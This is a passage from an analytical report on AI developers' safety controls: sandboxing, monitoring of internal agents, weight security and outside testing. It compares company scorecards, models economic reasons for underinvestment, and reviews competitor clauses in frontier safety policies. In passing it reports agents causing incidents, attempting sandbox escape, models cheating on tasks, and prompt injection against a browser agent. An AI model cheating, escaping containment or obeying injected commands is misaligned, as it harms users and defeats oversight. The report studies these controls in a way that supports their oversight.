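Weight security was the weakest area. The researchers looked for cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and two other companies earned one each. Only Anthropic documented an insider threat programme. The study gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The company scores add up to 8 of a possible 48 points, which matches the 17% figure.

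These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. The commitment on watermarks has the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for it. On weight security, by contrast, a company that publishes nothing scores zero, even if it has few weights to protect because it mostly uses other developers' models, or if it has excellent protection but keeps it secret. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could weaken it.

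### Grades for the developers of models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies and relies more on expert judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It published this edition in July, and its home page listed no newer one in early December.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

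| Company | Grade | Score (4.0 = A) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

A company's overall grade is a weak measure of the controls on its agents, because it also reflects whistleblowing policies, military contracts and lobbying. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a political position and not a control. The institute acknowledges that the experts' own views on AI risk inevitably shape the grades. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so part of its fall may be due to the experts having less evidence.

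One Future of Life Institute indicator covers how companies monitor and control their internal use of models. The institute found that OpenAI had described a monitor that runs across all its standard internal coding agents. Anthropic had promised to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It tied that promise to a capability threshold for automated research and presented stricter measures, such as internal compartments, only as recommendations to the whole industry.

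Google DeepMind committed to adding safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, if a risk assessment showed that the remaining risk from internal use was unacceptable. Meta promised to regularly assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate". The institute found no public plan for internal monitoring at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral or Z.ai, but Z.ai described several measures in its survey answers.

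### Six developers, control by control

The table below combines this evidence with what Anthropic and OpenAI have published since. "Stated" means the company says it uses the control. "Partly stated" means it describes the control for only some of its work, makes it conditional, or gives measures without saying what level of protection they reach. "Not disclosed" means researchers who examined the area recorded no public statement that the company uses the control. "Not assessed" means the comparisons above did not examine the control at that company. Dates show how recent the evidence is.

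| Company | Sandboxing by default | Real-time monitoring of internal agents | Transcript review | Stated weight-security level | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly stated, Oct 2026 | Partly stated, Aug 2026 | Stated, Aug 2026 | Partly stated, Aug 2026 | Partly stated, June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Partly stated, Oct 2026 | Stated, Aug 2026 | Stated, June 2026 | Partly stated, Dec 2024 | Partly stated, June 2026 |
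| Google | Not assessed | Partly stated, June 2026 | Not disclosed, June 2026 | Partly stated, June 2026 | Partly stated, June 2026 |
| Meta | Not assessed | Partly stated, June 2026 | Not disclosed, June 2026 | Not disclosed, Dec 2024 | Partly stated, June 2026 |
| xAI | Not assessed | Not disclosed, June 2026 | Not disclosed, June 2026 | Not assessed | Not disclosed, June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not assessed | Stated, June 2026 | Stated, June 2026 | Not assessed | Not disclosed, June 2026 |

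The sandboxing listed for Anthropic covers its evaluations, and the sandboxing listed for OpenAI covers its training environments. Neither company has said that all its internal agents run in sealed environments. From what the two companies have said, OpenAI's monitor covers more of its agents than Anthropic's does.

No company has a "stated" entry in the column on weight security. Google comes closest, because its framework refers to security levels developed by the research organisation RAND, which describe how capable an attacker the defences should withstand. But specifying the level a model needs doesn't show that the company has reached it. Weight security matters less for Z.ai, because it publishes the weights of its leading models for anyone to download.

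Four companies have let outsiders test their models, which is different from letting them inspect the company's own sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI's testers have included American and British government institutes and several private organisations. It also showed the British institute the design of some of its safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside tests finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. Anthropic's framework provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, although one of the Future of Life Institute's experts found "no independent audit".

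OpenAI's entry may already be out of date. In *AI #195*, a newsletter from late 2026, Zvi mentions the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". If these evaluators have access similar to an employee's, they could examine the controls themselves.

The timing of the evidence favours Anthropic and OpenAI. Both published long accounts of their security after their agents had caused incidents, while the evidence for the other four companies ends before those incidents. Google or Meta may have introduced similar controls over the summer but had no incident that obliged them to explain what they had done. The table is therefore a better guide to what each company has said about its security than to which company is safest.

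### Why silence is weak evidence

A company can have a control, or at least claim to have one, without describing it publicly. The Future of Life Institute searched for a public plan by Z.ai to monitor internal use and found none. In the survey, however, Z.ai said that it logs all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analyses all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live. Without these survey answers, Z.ai would have appeared no different from xAI.

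A company's silence about a control is stronger evidence that it lacks the control when companies that use it usually say so. If 50 of 100 companies use a control, 30 of those 50 say so, and no company claims it falsely, then 20 of the 70 silent companies use it, or 29%. If only five of the 50 users say so, then 45 of the 95 silent companies use it, or 47%, which is close to the 50% rate among all companies.

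Weight security probably resembles the second case. An attacker could use a description of the defences, so companies with strong protection have good reason to say little. The Future of Life Institute declined to assess investment in weight security because companies rarely disclose it. The 11 zeros for weight security at the end of 2024 are therefore poor evidence that those companies left their weights exposed.

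A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults, can't work unless outsiders know about it. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 companies had earned no points for bounties or similar schemes that cover their AI systems. A zero therefore very probably means that the company had no effective scheme. The same reasoning applies to a stop button, which users have to know about to use.

Disclosure can also fall while controls stay the same. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores how much developers reveal about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers added indicators and companies between the two editions, so it is uncertain whether transparency fell, and inferring a change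 in security would take a further step. IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, but in 2024 it was among the companies that scored no points for weight security. A company can disclose a lot about its training data without disclosing who can copy its models.

### Why disclosure doesn't prove that a control works

A company may describe a control accurately but fail to apply it everywhere. Examples include the test environments behind Anthropic's July incidents and the OpenAI workloads that did not yet have safer environments in August. A table compiled in June could have marked both companies "stated" for sandboxing based on honest statements.

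Researchers who compare the companies can't correct for this. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented the measures its framework requires for the risks it has detected, but no outsider has published a check of that answer. Z.ai's survey answers are also unchecked, and they consist largely of options ticked on a list, with no information on how many alerts its monitor raises or what staff do about them.

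The public may learn little from an outside security test if the company doesn't publish the results. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, says a security firm ran a penetration test on its Breeze agents, meaning the firm tried to break into them. Staufer and colleagues found no published details of the method or the results. Readers can't tell whether the testers found nothing, found faults that HubSpot then fixed, or barely tested the agents' tools.

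Outsiders can test some model behavior without the company's help. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how models behave as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time in 25 scenarios where a model could score well without doing the task, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on prompt injection. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

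These results cover the models but not the sandboxes and monitors around them, so they can't fill gaps in the table. They do suggest where a missing control would matter most. A company whose model often cheats needs a monitor more than a company whose model rarely does, and xAI had disclosed no plan for internal monitoring by June. A single grade for a company can also mislead, since two of Google's current models scored near opposite ends of the range on different tests.

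### The differences that remain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank near the top in all three comparisons. All three comparisons reward companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A gap of a few points, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in the White House study, could easily come from a few more pages of documentation.

Secrecy can't explain some differences between companies' policies, because the companies involved have described what they do. By June 2026, OpenAI had a monitor running on all its standard internal coding agents, while Google DeepMind had promised monitoring only if an assessment called for it. xAI has said nothing about internal monitoring, which makes such monitoring less likely but doesn't rule it out. There is stronger evidence that xAI lacks an advisory, audit or oversight body, because one of the Future of Life Institute's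 experts found that its published risk management framework doesn't provide for one.

The evidence is even stronger for differences between kinds of control. Of the same 30 agents, 20 have a documented way to stop them, nine have a documented sandbox and three have documented outside testing. General secrecy probably doesn't explain these differences, because it should affect all safety features equally. Companies might have a specific reason to keep quiet about sandboxes, since details could help an attacker. But a company can announce an independent test without revealing sensitive details, and customers would probably like to hear about it. Outside testing of agents was therefore almost certainly rare at the end of 2025, at least among products on sale.

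Adoption also still differs between companies that make models and companies that build products on them. Most developers in the AI Agent Index, other than the model makers, rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. All four agents with their own safety evaluations come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all three with outside testing come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Across eight safety fields, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the entries for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat applications.

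Part of this gap exists because the index gives a product no credit for tests of its underlying model. A small company could reasonably rely on OpenAI's tests of a GPT model for some risks, but those tests can't show what happens when the company connects the model to its own tools. Perplexity's Comet browser completes tasks with little chance for the user to intervene. The researchers found no safety evaluation, outside testing or documented sandbox for it. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could give Comet commands through malicious text on a web page.

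General secrecy doesn't explain the silence of the business platforms' makers either, since they readily publish security certificates. Only five of the 30 agents in the index lacked any documented compliance standard. HubSpot lists several, including standards for data protection and the handling of health records. These certificates cover things corporate customers have asked software suppliers about for years, but they don't show how far an agent can go beyond its task.

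Documentation for seven of the 13 business platforms describes guardrails that customers can set up for their agents, but no sandbox or other containment. These companies openly leave some of the security work to their customers. A customer knows what its agent is for and which files the agent needs but can't examine the model, and the platform company can't foresee every use. An agent can run without a sandbox because neither company built one, even if both companies' published documents are accurate.

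## Why a control worth its cost to society can be a loss to the firm

A company deciding whether to build a sandbox compares the cost of the sandbox with what an accident would cost the company. Other people's losses count only if the company has to pay for them or chooses to care about them. It may therefore reject a control that would save society far more than it costs, and competition from a rival can lead it to reject more of them. The examples below use invented round figures, not estimates for any real company.

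### What one firm would spend

The simplest case is a firm with no competitors. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model how much such a firm should spend to protect a set of information, and note that the same reasoning could apply to other assets. The firm stands to lose an amount L. If it spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z lowers that probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less, and no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, so it is indifferent between paying $10m for certain and facing a 1% chance of losing $1bn.

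One formula with these properties puts the probability of a breach at v/(az + 1), where a measures how well the spending works. Suppose that an attack, or an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox, is certain to come each year. The firm then wants to make the sum of its spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

z + vL/(az + 1)

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when avL/(az + 1)² = 1, which gives

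z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Let v be 4%, a be 0.1 per $1m and L be $1bn. Then avL is 4, its square root is 2, and the firm spends $10m. This halves the chance of a breach to 2% and cuts the expected loss from $40m to $20m. A second $10m would save only another $6.7m, so the firm does not spend it.

The firm in this example spends a quarter of its original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb find that for two broad classes of formula, the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of that loss and is usually well below it. The best amount can also be zero. With the figures above, a firm that stood to lose less than $250m would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save less than it cost. Gordon and Loeb also show that, under some assumptions, a firm does best to leave its most vulnerable information unprotected because protecting it would be too expensive. A company whose agent has to browse the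 open web could decide to leave the agent unprotected for the same reason.

### External cost

Now suppose the accident would do $10bn of damage, of which the firm would bear $1bn. The other $9bn is an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than the firm that caused it. If L is the full $10bn, the formula gives about $53m of spending instead of $10m, and the yearly chance of a breach falls to about 0.6%.

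Spending the additional $43m would reduce society's total expected losses by about $137m a year. But the firm's own expected loss would fall by only about $14m, leaving it roughly $30m worse off, so even a careful, well-informed firm could refuse. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) gives the same reason why private companies may rationally invest too little in cybersecurity. This problem doesn't require competition, since a monopolist would underspend in the same way.

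Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model, because people facing ruin are no longer indifferent to risk. A society that fears a $10bn accident would probably want more than $53m of spending, so the true gap may be wider. The model also covers a single period in which everything happens at once, so it leaves out the advantage of getting to market first.

### Adding a rival

Suppose two similar firms are each considering the same control, such as rebuilding their sandboxes to block outbound traffic by default. At each firm, the control would cut the yearly chance of a $10bn harm from 4% to 1%, which is worth $300m a year to society. Each firm bears 10% of any harm its agents cause, so its own share of the gain is $30m a year.

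The control costs a firm that adopts it $20m directly and up to $80m through delay. Of the $80m, $75m is business that goes to the rival if the rival doesn't adopt the control. If both firms adopt it, neither overtakes the other, and delay costs each only the remaining $5m. The table gives the yearly results in millions of dollars, compared with neither firm adopting.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
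|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts** | Firm +5, rival +5 | Firm −70, rival +75 |
| **Firm does not adopt** | Firm +75, rival −70 | Firm 0, rival 0 |

If the rival adopts the control, the firm gains $75m by not adopting it and $5m by adopting it. If the rival doesn't adopt, the firm gains nothing by not adopting and loses $70m by adopting. Not adopting is better by $70m in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm adopts, although both would be better off if both did.

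The public has much more at stake than the firms. If both firms adopted the control, outsiders would gain $540m a year and the firms would gain $10m between them. If only one did, there would still be a net gain of $275m, because most of what that firm lost would go to its rival. These figures leave out what customers lose by waiting longer for a better product. If that loss were large enough, the control would not be worth having.

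The firm rejects the control because it has a rival and because others bear some of the harm. If the firm bore all the harm, it would gain $200m by adopting the control, even if its rival didn't adopt it. If it had no rival, it would gain $5m by adopting, even with others bearing some of the harm. But if the direct cost were $40m instead of $20m, the firm would lose $15m even without a rival, so competition wouldn't be the reason it refused. And if only $4m of business would move to the rival, the firm would adopt despite the competition. Competition therefore explains a missing control only when the firm would have adopted it without a rival and would lose enough business to the rival to change its decision.

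The firm would adopt the control, whatever its rival did, if it faced a penalty of more than $70m a year for not adopting. It would also adopt if its share of the harm rose from 10% to more than one third, because its gain from the control would then exceed the $100m cost of adopting alone.

### When competitors can cooperate

Both firms would gain from a deal to adopt the control together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examine when AI companies could reach and keep such a deal. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They call a company cooperative if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. A cooperative company can still compete on everything else.

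Suppose a firm believes that its rival will cooperate with probability p. It does better to cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is the firm's result if both firms cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other cooperates, and d if neither does. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favor cooperation: more trust (higher p), a larger shared gain (higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (higher b), a smaller advantage from holding out (lower c), and a worse result when neither cooperates (lower d).

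In the example, a is 5, b is −70, c is 75 and d is 0. The left side of the inequality is always 70 lower than the right side, whatever p is, so the firm would not adopt the control even if it were certain that its rival would. Trust could change its decision only if the payoffs changed first. Suppose a fine cancelled the $75m gain from holding out alone but left the loss from adopting alone at $70m. The firm would then adopt if it were more than 93% sure that its rival would too. If the loss from adopting alone also fell to $10m, it would need to be only 67% sure.

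Firms may also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each keeps the control only as long as the other does. Dropping it brings a firm $75m once and nothing afterwards, while keeping it brings $5m every year. A firm would keep the control if it values a dollar next year at more than about 93 cents today. Askell and colleagues agree that repeated dealings make cooperation easier and warn that their one-round game may be too pessimistic.

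But repetition helps only if firms can see what their rivals do, and a company can't easily tell whether a competitor has let its sandboxes lapse. If cheating took two years to discover, a dollar next year would have to be worth about 97 cents today for firms to keep cooperating. And if firms expect the race to end soon, the $5m from each later year counts for little. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make development more like a single round.

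They also ask why pharmaceutical companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies pay for more of the harm. In the example, this would mean raising the firm's share above one third. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly accepts that companies have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear regulation. He adds that fear of antitrust action may keep AI companies from making even a beneficial deal.

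Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of such deals. A price war is also a collective action problem for the firms in it, as Askell and colleagues point out, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. An agreement between competitors to slow down together is good for the public only if the harm it prevents is greater than what customers lose.

### More competitors and more information

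*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's safety matters. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

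A success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0. A losing team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

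The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. Setting μ = 2 makes the greatest possible difference in skill count twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

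With five teams, each is less likely to win at any given level of safety, so it has less to lose from making a possible victory more dangerous, while cutting safety still improves its chances. Information also increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all teams have full information, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows, so the risk is higher when the two are close. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

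Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Complete information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

Askell and colleagues recommend openness between companies because it builds trust. They mean openness about what companies intend and do about safety, so their recommendation is consistent with the finding about information, which concerns teams in the race learning how capable their rivals are. A company could show its competitors that its sandboxes work without showing them how good its next model is. Today's AI companies do nearly the opposite by publishing their benchmark scores and keeping much of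 their security private.

Ordinary commercial competition is less severe than the race model, in which there is one prize and a single finish, and a company that loses a few months can't recover. Askell and colleagues say the race could instead be a perpetual one to stay ahead, and they acknowledge that coming first may bring no advantage. A later entrant can copy research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If a firm lost little by moving second, the $75m in the two-firm example would shrink, and so would the pressure to drop the control.

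### When a rival's accident is also the firm's problem

In the two-firm example, a firm suffers only from accidents that its own agents cause. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study cases in which one firm's lapse can hurt another. They begin with two airlines. Each can screen the bags it checks in but has no time to screen bags transferred from the other.

In their illustration, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bomb in its own bags. It also faces a 10% chance of receiving one from the other airline, if that airline doesn't screen either. If both screen, each pays 185. If only one does, it pays 185 and still expects to lose 100 to transferred bags, a total of 285, while the other expects to lose 200. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280, which is 200 from its own bags plus 80 from the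 other's. (The 100 becomes 80 because a second bomb adds nothing to the loss if the first has already gone off.)

An airline whose competitor screens should therefore screen too, since 185 is less than 200. An airline whose competitor doesn't screen shouldn't either, since 280 is less than 285. There are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does, and both airlines prefer the first. An airline that is certain its competitor will screen will do so too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still hold out. A fine of just over 5 for not screening would also get both airlines to screen.

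The incentive to act alone can almost disappear when many parties depend on each other. Kunreuther and Heal extend the example to a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and losses, an owner whose neighbours are all unprotected should pay at most 180 to protect a machine in a network of two, about 77 in a network of ten, and about 1 in a network of 50. The protection still works against direct attacks, but in a large network another machine will probably pass on the infection anyway.

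AI companies depend on each other in some of these ways. An attacker who compromises a tool that many companies' agents use can reach all of them. One company's accident could also expose the whole industry, including careful companies, to distrust or restrictions. A company that expects a rival to cause such an accident gains less from its own caution. But adoption by a few companies may be enough to get the rest to adopt too. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) identifies the smallest group whose adoption would move everyone else to the better equilibrium.

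So it matters a great deal which of the two games the companies are playing. A company that says it would adopt a control as soon as its competitors did is describing the airlines' problem. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing and then take the $75m, so the statement proves little until the competitors adopt the control.

### Security that buyers can't see

Customers could in principle reward a careful company by paying more for its agents. Suppose 1,000 business customers would each pay an extra $100,000 a year for an agent they knew was confined. That $100m a year would cover the full cost of adopting alone in the two-firm example.

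But if customers can't tell which agents are confined and believe that half of them are, they might pay $50,000 more for any agent. A company would collect an extra $50m whether or not it had the control, so it would make more money without it. Customers who understood this would stop paying extra, and companies that had adopted the control would get no extra revenue from it.

Askell and colleagues compare buyers of AI systems with airline passengers, who can't judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers may learn from accidents, but only after someone has been harmed, and a product with a small chance of a terrible accident can look safe for years. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 paper on the Bank of Canada's website, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients and may signal their security spending to attract business. The firms still invest too little in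 equilibrium. In that model, a regulator could correct this by setting a minimum standard or shifting losses from clients to firms.

Even perfectly informed customers would pay mainly for their own protection. A business that buys an email agent wants it to resist hidden instructions to leak messages. The business has much less reason to pay for a monitor that stops the developer's test agents from breaking into a university's server. Better information could therefore close the gap between a control's value to society and its value to the firm when the control protects customers, but leave most of that gap when it protects strangers.

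### Where the assumptions fail

The argument applies only when a control costs a lot, the harm it prevents falls mostly outside the firm, and a rival can profit from the delay the control causes. Many controls on AI agents don't meet all three conditions.

Writing an agent's boundaries into its instructions takes minutes and delays nothing. Suppose it costs a firm $10,000 a year in staff time. If the firm would bear $1bn of a $10bn harm, the instruction pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that harm by 0.001 percentage points. The rival's decision doesn't matter, because the firm loses no business to it by adding the instruction. When a cheap control is missing, the company has more likely overlooked it or misjudged the risk. Askell and colleagues allow for this, noting that companies may fail to cooperate without intending to. Competition could still contribute indirectly, since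 people in a hurry overlook things, but the payoffs in the table don't explain the omission.

A control that customers can see and want may bring in business rather than lose it. In the two-firm example, the firm would adopt the control if doing so attracted more than $70m a year from customers who would otherwise choose a less secure rival, the same amount as the penalty that would reverse its choice. Customers can try a stop button themselves but usually have to rely on the developer's description of a sandbox, which may be why more agents on sale have a documented stop button than a documented sandbox.

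Some harms fall mainly on the firm. A developer whose weights leak loses much of what it has spent on training, so its share of the total harm is probably well above one third. If it bore 60%, it would gain $80m from a control with the same costs and effects as in the example, even if its rival did nothing. An accident with an agent can also cost the developer more than the compensation it pays, because it may have to stop training while it investigates.

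A firm bases its decision on the loss it expects, which can be low even when the law makes it responsible for the harm. It may underestimate the chance of an accident, and it can't pay more than it has. If an accident causes $10bn of harm, a firm worth $2bn can lose at most one fifth of that, which is less than the one third needed to change its decision. A firm worth $100bn could pay the full amount. Liability should therefore influence large developers more than small ones, as long as they believe that the accident could happen to them.

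Even a company that expects to bear the harm from its own accident may cut precautions if losing the race seems just as bad. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winning team gets nothing if it causes a disaster, but it still cuts its precautions when enmity (how bad each team considers a rival's victory) is high. When enmity is zero, every team chooses complete safety. A company that regards second place as ruin would behave more like a high-enmity team.

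The people who make up a company may also care about strangers. Askell and colleagues assume that firms seek only profit so that they can study a bad case, but they don't find the assumption plausible. In the two-firm example, a firm would adopt the control alone if it counted every dollar of harm to outsiders as about 26 cents of its own. Askell and colleagues expect motives other than profit to almost always favour caution. That seems too optimistic for a company whose leaders think a competitor would handle powerful AI badly. Concern for the public could give those leaders high enmity towards the competitor and lead them to accept more risk to stay ahead.

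Finally, a company can usually apply a control to only part of its work. Suppose that one fifth of a firm's agent work causes four fifths of the risk, and that costs are proportional to the work covered. Controlling only that fifth would cost $20m, including lost business, and save the firm $24m, so the firm would do it even if its rival did nothing. Extending the control to the rest would cost another $80m and save the firm only $6m, although the public would gain far more. Before October 2026, Anthropic cut off internet access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. That fits this calculation, but a company with limited engineering time would also start with its most dangerous work if it had no competitors.

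## What companies' policies, pauses and releases show about competitive pressure

AI companies rarely explain why they left out a control, so it is hard to show that a competitor influenced the decision. The strongest written evidence comes from their frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities that call for extra safeguards. Several companies state in these policies that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. Companies' actions provide further evidence. Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models, paused training and withheld releases while competitors were free to carry on.

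### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. In the May 2025 version, it still promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that its safeguards met the required standard. It could use faster interim measures, such as blocking certain answers, if they gave the same assurance.

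The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund call an "escape clause". In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the policy's second version, from October 2024. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate.

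A competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise by doing something fairly ordinary. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the company's promise to pause. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

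Anthropic's policy change is unusually direct evidence that competition affects a company's promises, because the company itself says so. It is weaker evidence about controls already in use, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The change mainly affects future safeguards. The old policy would have required security strong enough to keep model weights from state-level hackers once models became more dangerous. Anthropic now only recommends that level of security to the industry.

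Anthropic also had reasons to rewrite its policy that would apply even to a company without competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has stressed how much effort the existing protections took and claims that the highest security standards aren't yet achievable.

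In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
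| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of the three requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. In the two-firm example, this is when a firm loses most by adopting a control alone. The second commitment also applies only if every competitor qualifies, so a single careless one frees Anthropic from it. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too. Under the current text, it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

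Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July, Anthropic would consider a model "highly capable" if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, probably because of automated research.

Anthropic could be closer to that threshold than it sounds. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic. METR's measure is narrower than the policy's, which covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares them with progress made without much help from AI. So the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic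 has crossed its threshold, but the first two commitments could start to matter fairly soon.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. If they are right, dropping the promise to pause changed the company's likely behaviour less than critics feared. They also warn that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

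### Similar clauses at other companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

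Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on what other developers did, because those safeguards would do society much less good unless every relevant developer used them. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

Meta's 2025 framework placed a model in the most serious risk category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A dangerous model might therefore fall outside that category if a competitor's product could already do the same things.

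Under its clause, OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it after a competitor has acted, but it needs evidence that the competitor was careless. Anthropic used to do the same, but it now starts from a lower standard and promises to do more if its competitors are careful or far behind. It admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they are. Since companies keep much of their security private, such uncertainty is likely, and the stronger safeguards will tend to stay in place at OpenAI and remain optional at Anthropic.

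All these clauses concern catastrophic harm, so they don't explain why a company left a test environment connected to the internet or let a monitor read only a sample of transcripts.

### What Anthropic told investors

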